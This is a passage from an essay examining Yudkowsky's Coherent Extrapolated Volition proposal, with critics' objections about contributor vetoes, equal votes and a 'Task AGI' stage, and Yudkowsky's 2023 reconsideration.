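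The same page offers a new response to Christian Rovner's worry about a selfish majority. Suppose 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would let anyone create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would first extrapolate everyone, then those who contributed to the project, giving more weight to larger contributions. The extrapolated contributors could only approve or reject the result of the first extrapolation. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate humanity again without the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. A second rejection would shut the AI down.

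This might have reassured Rovner, but it gives the project's contributors a veto that nobody else has. If the al-Qaeda programmers of Yudkowsky's 2004 example built the AI, their extrapolated selves could reject a future in which most people gave up Islam. The second round also relies on a moral rule that the programmers wrote, and Yudkowsky had been reluctant to allow such a rule when Rovner asked for rights.

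Yudkowsky defends giving everyone alive an equal vote as the obvious arrangement for people who want to avoid a fight over the world. One reader of the page objected that this would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it seemed a poor way to avoid a conflict with them.

Yudkowsky no longer proposes CEV as the goal of a first AI. Its developers would have to get an open-ended mission right on the first attempt, using terms such as "know more" that themselves involve many value judgements. If AGI is twenty years away or less, he thinks it wiser to start with a "Task AGI", which would do a relatively simple job that removed the immediate danger. The developers could agree beforehand to use CEV for their second AI.

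This partly answers Hibbard's question about what would stop competitors while CEV was unfinished. But whoever controlled the Task AGI would have enormous power in the meantime, and might not keep the agreement. Yudkowsky suggests setting up checks and commitments early, but doesn't say how they would be enforced.

In a signed note from 2023, he accepted Cederborg's point about the random draw and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably notice such a flaw, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try, even with a long time to think. He still described CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence that its builders could align perfectly.
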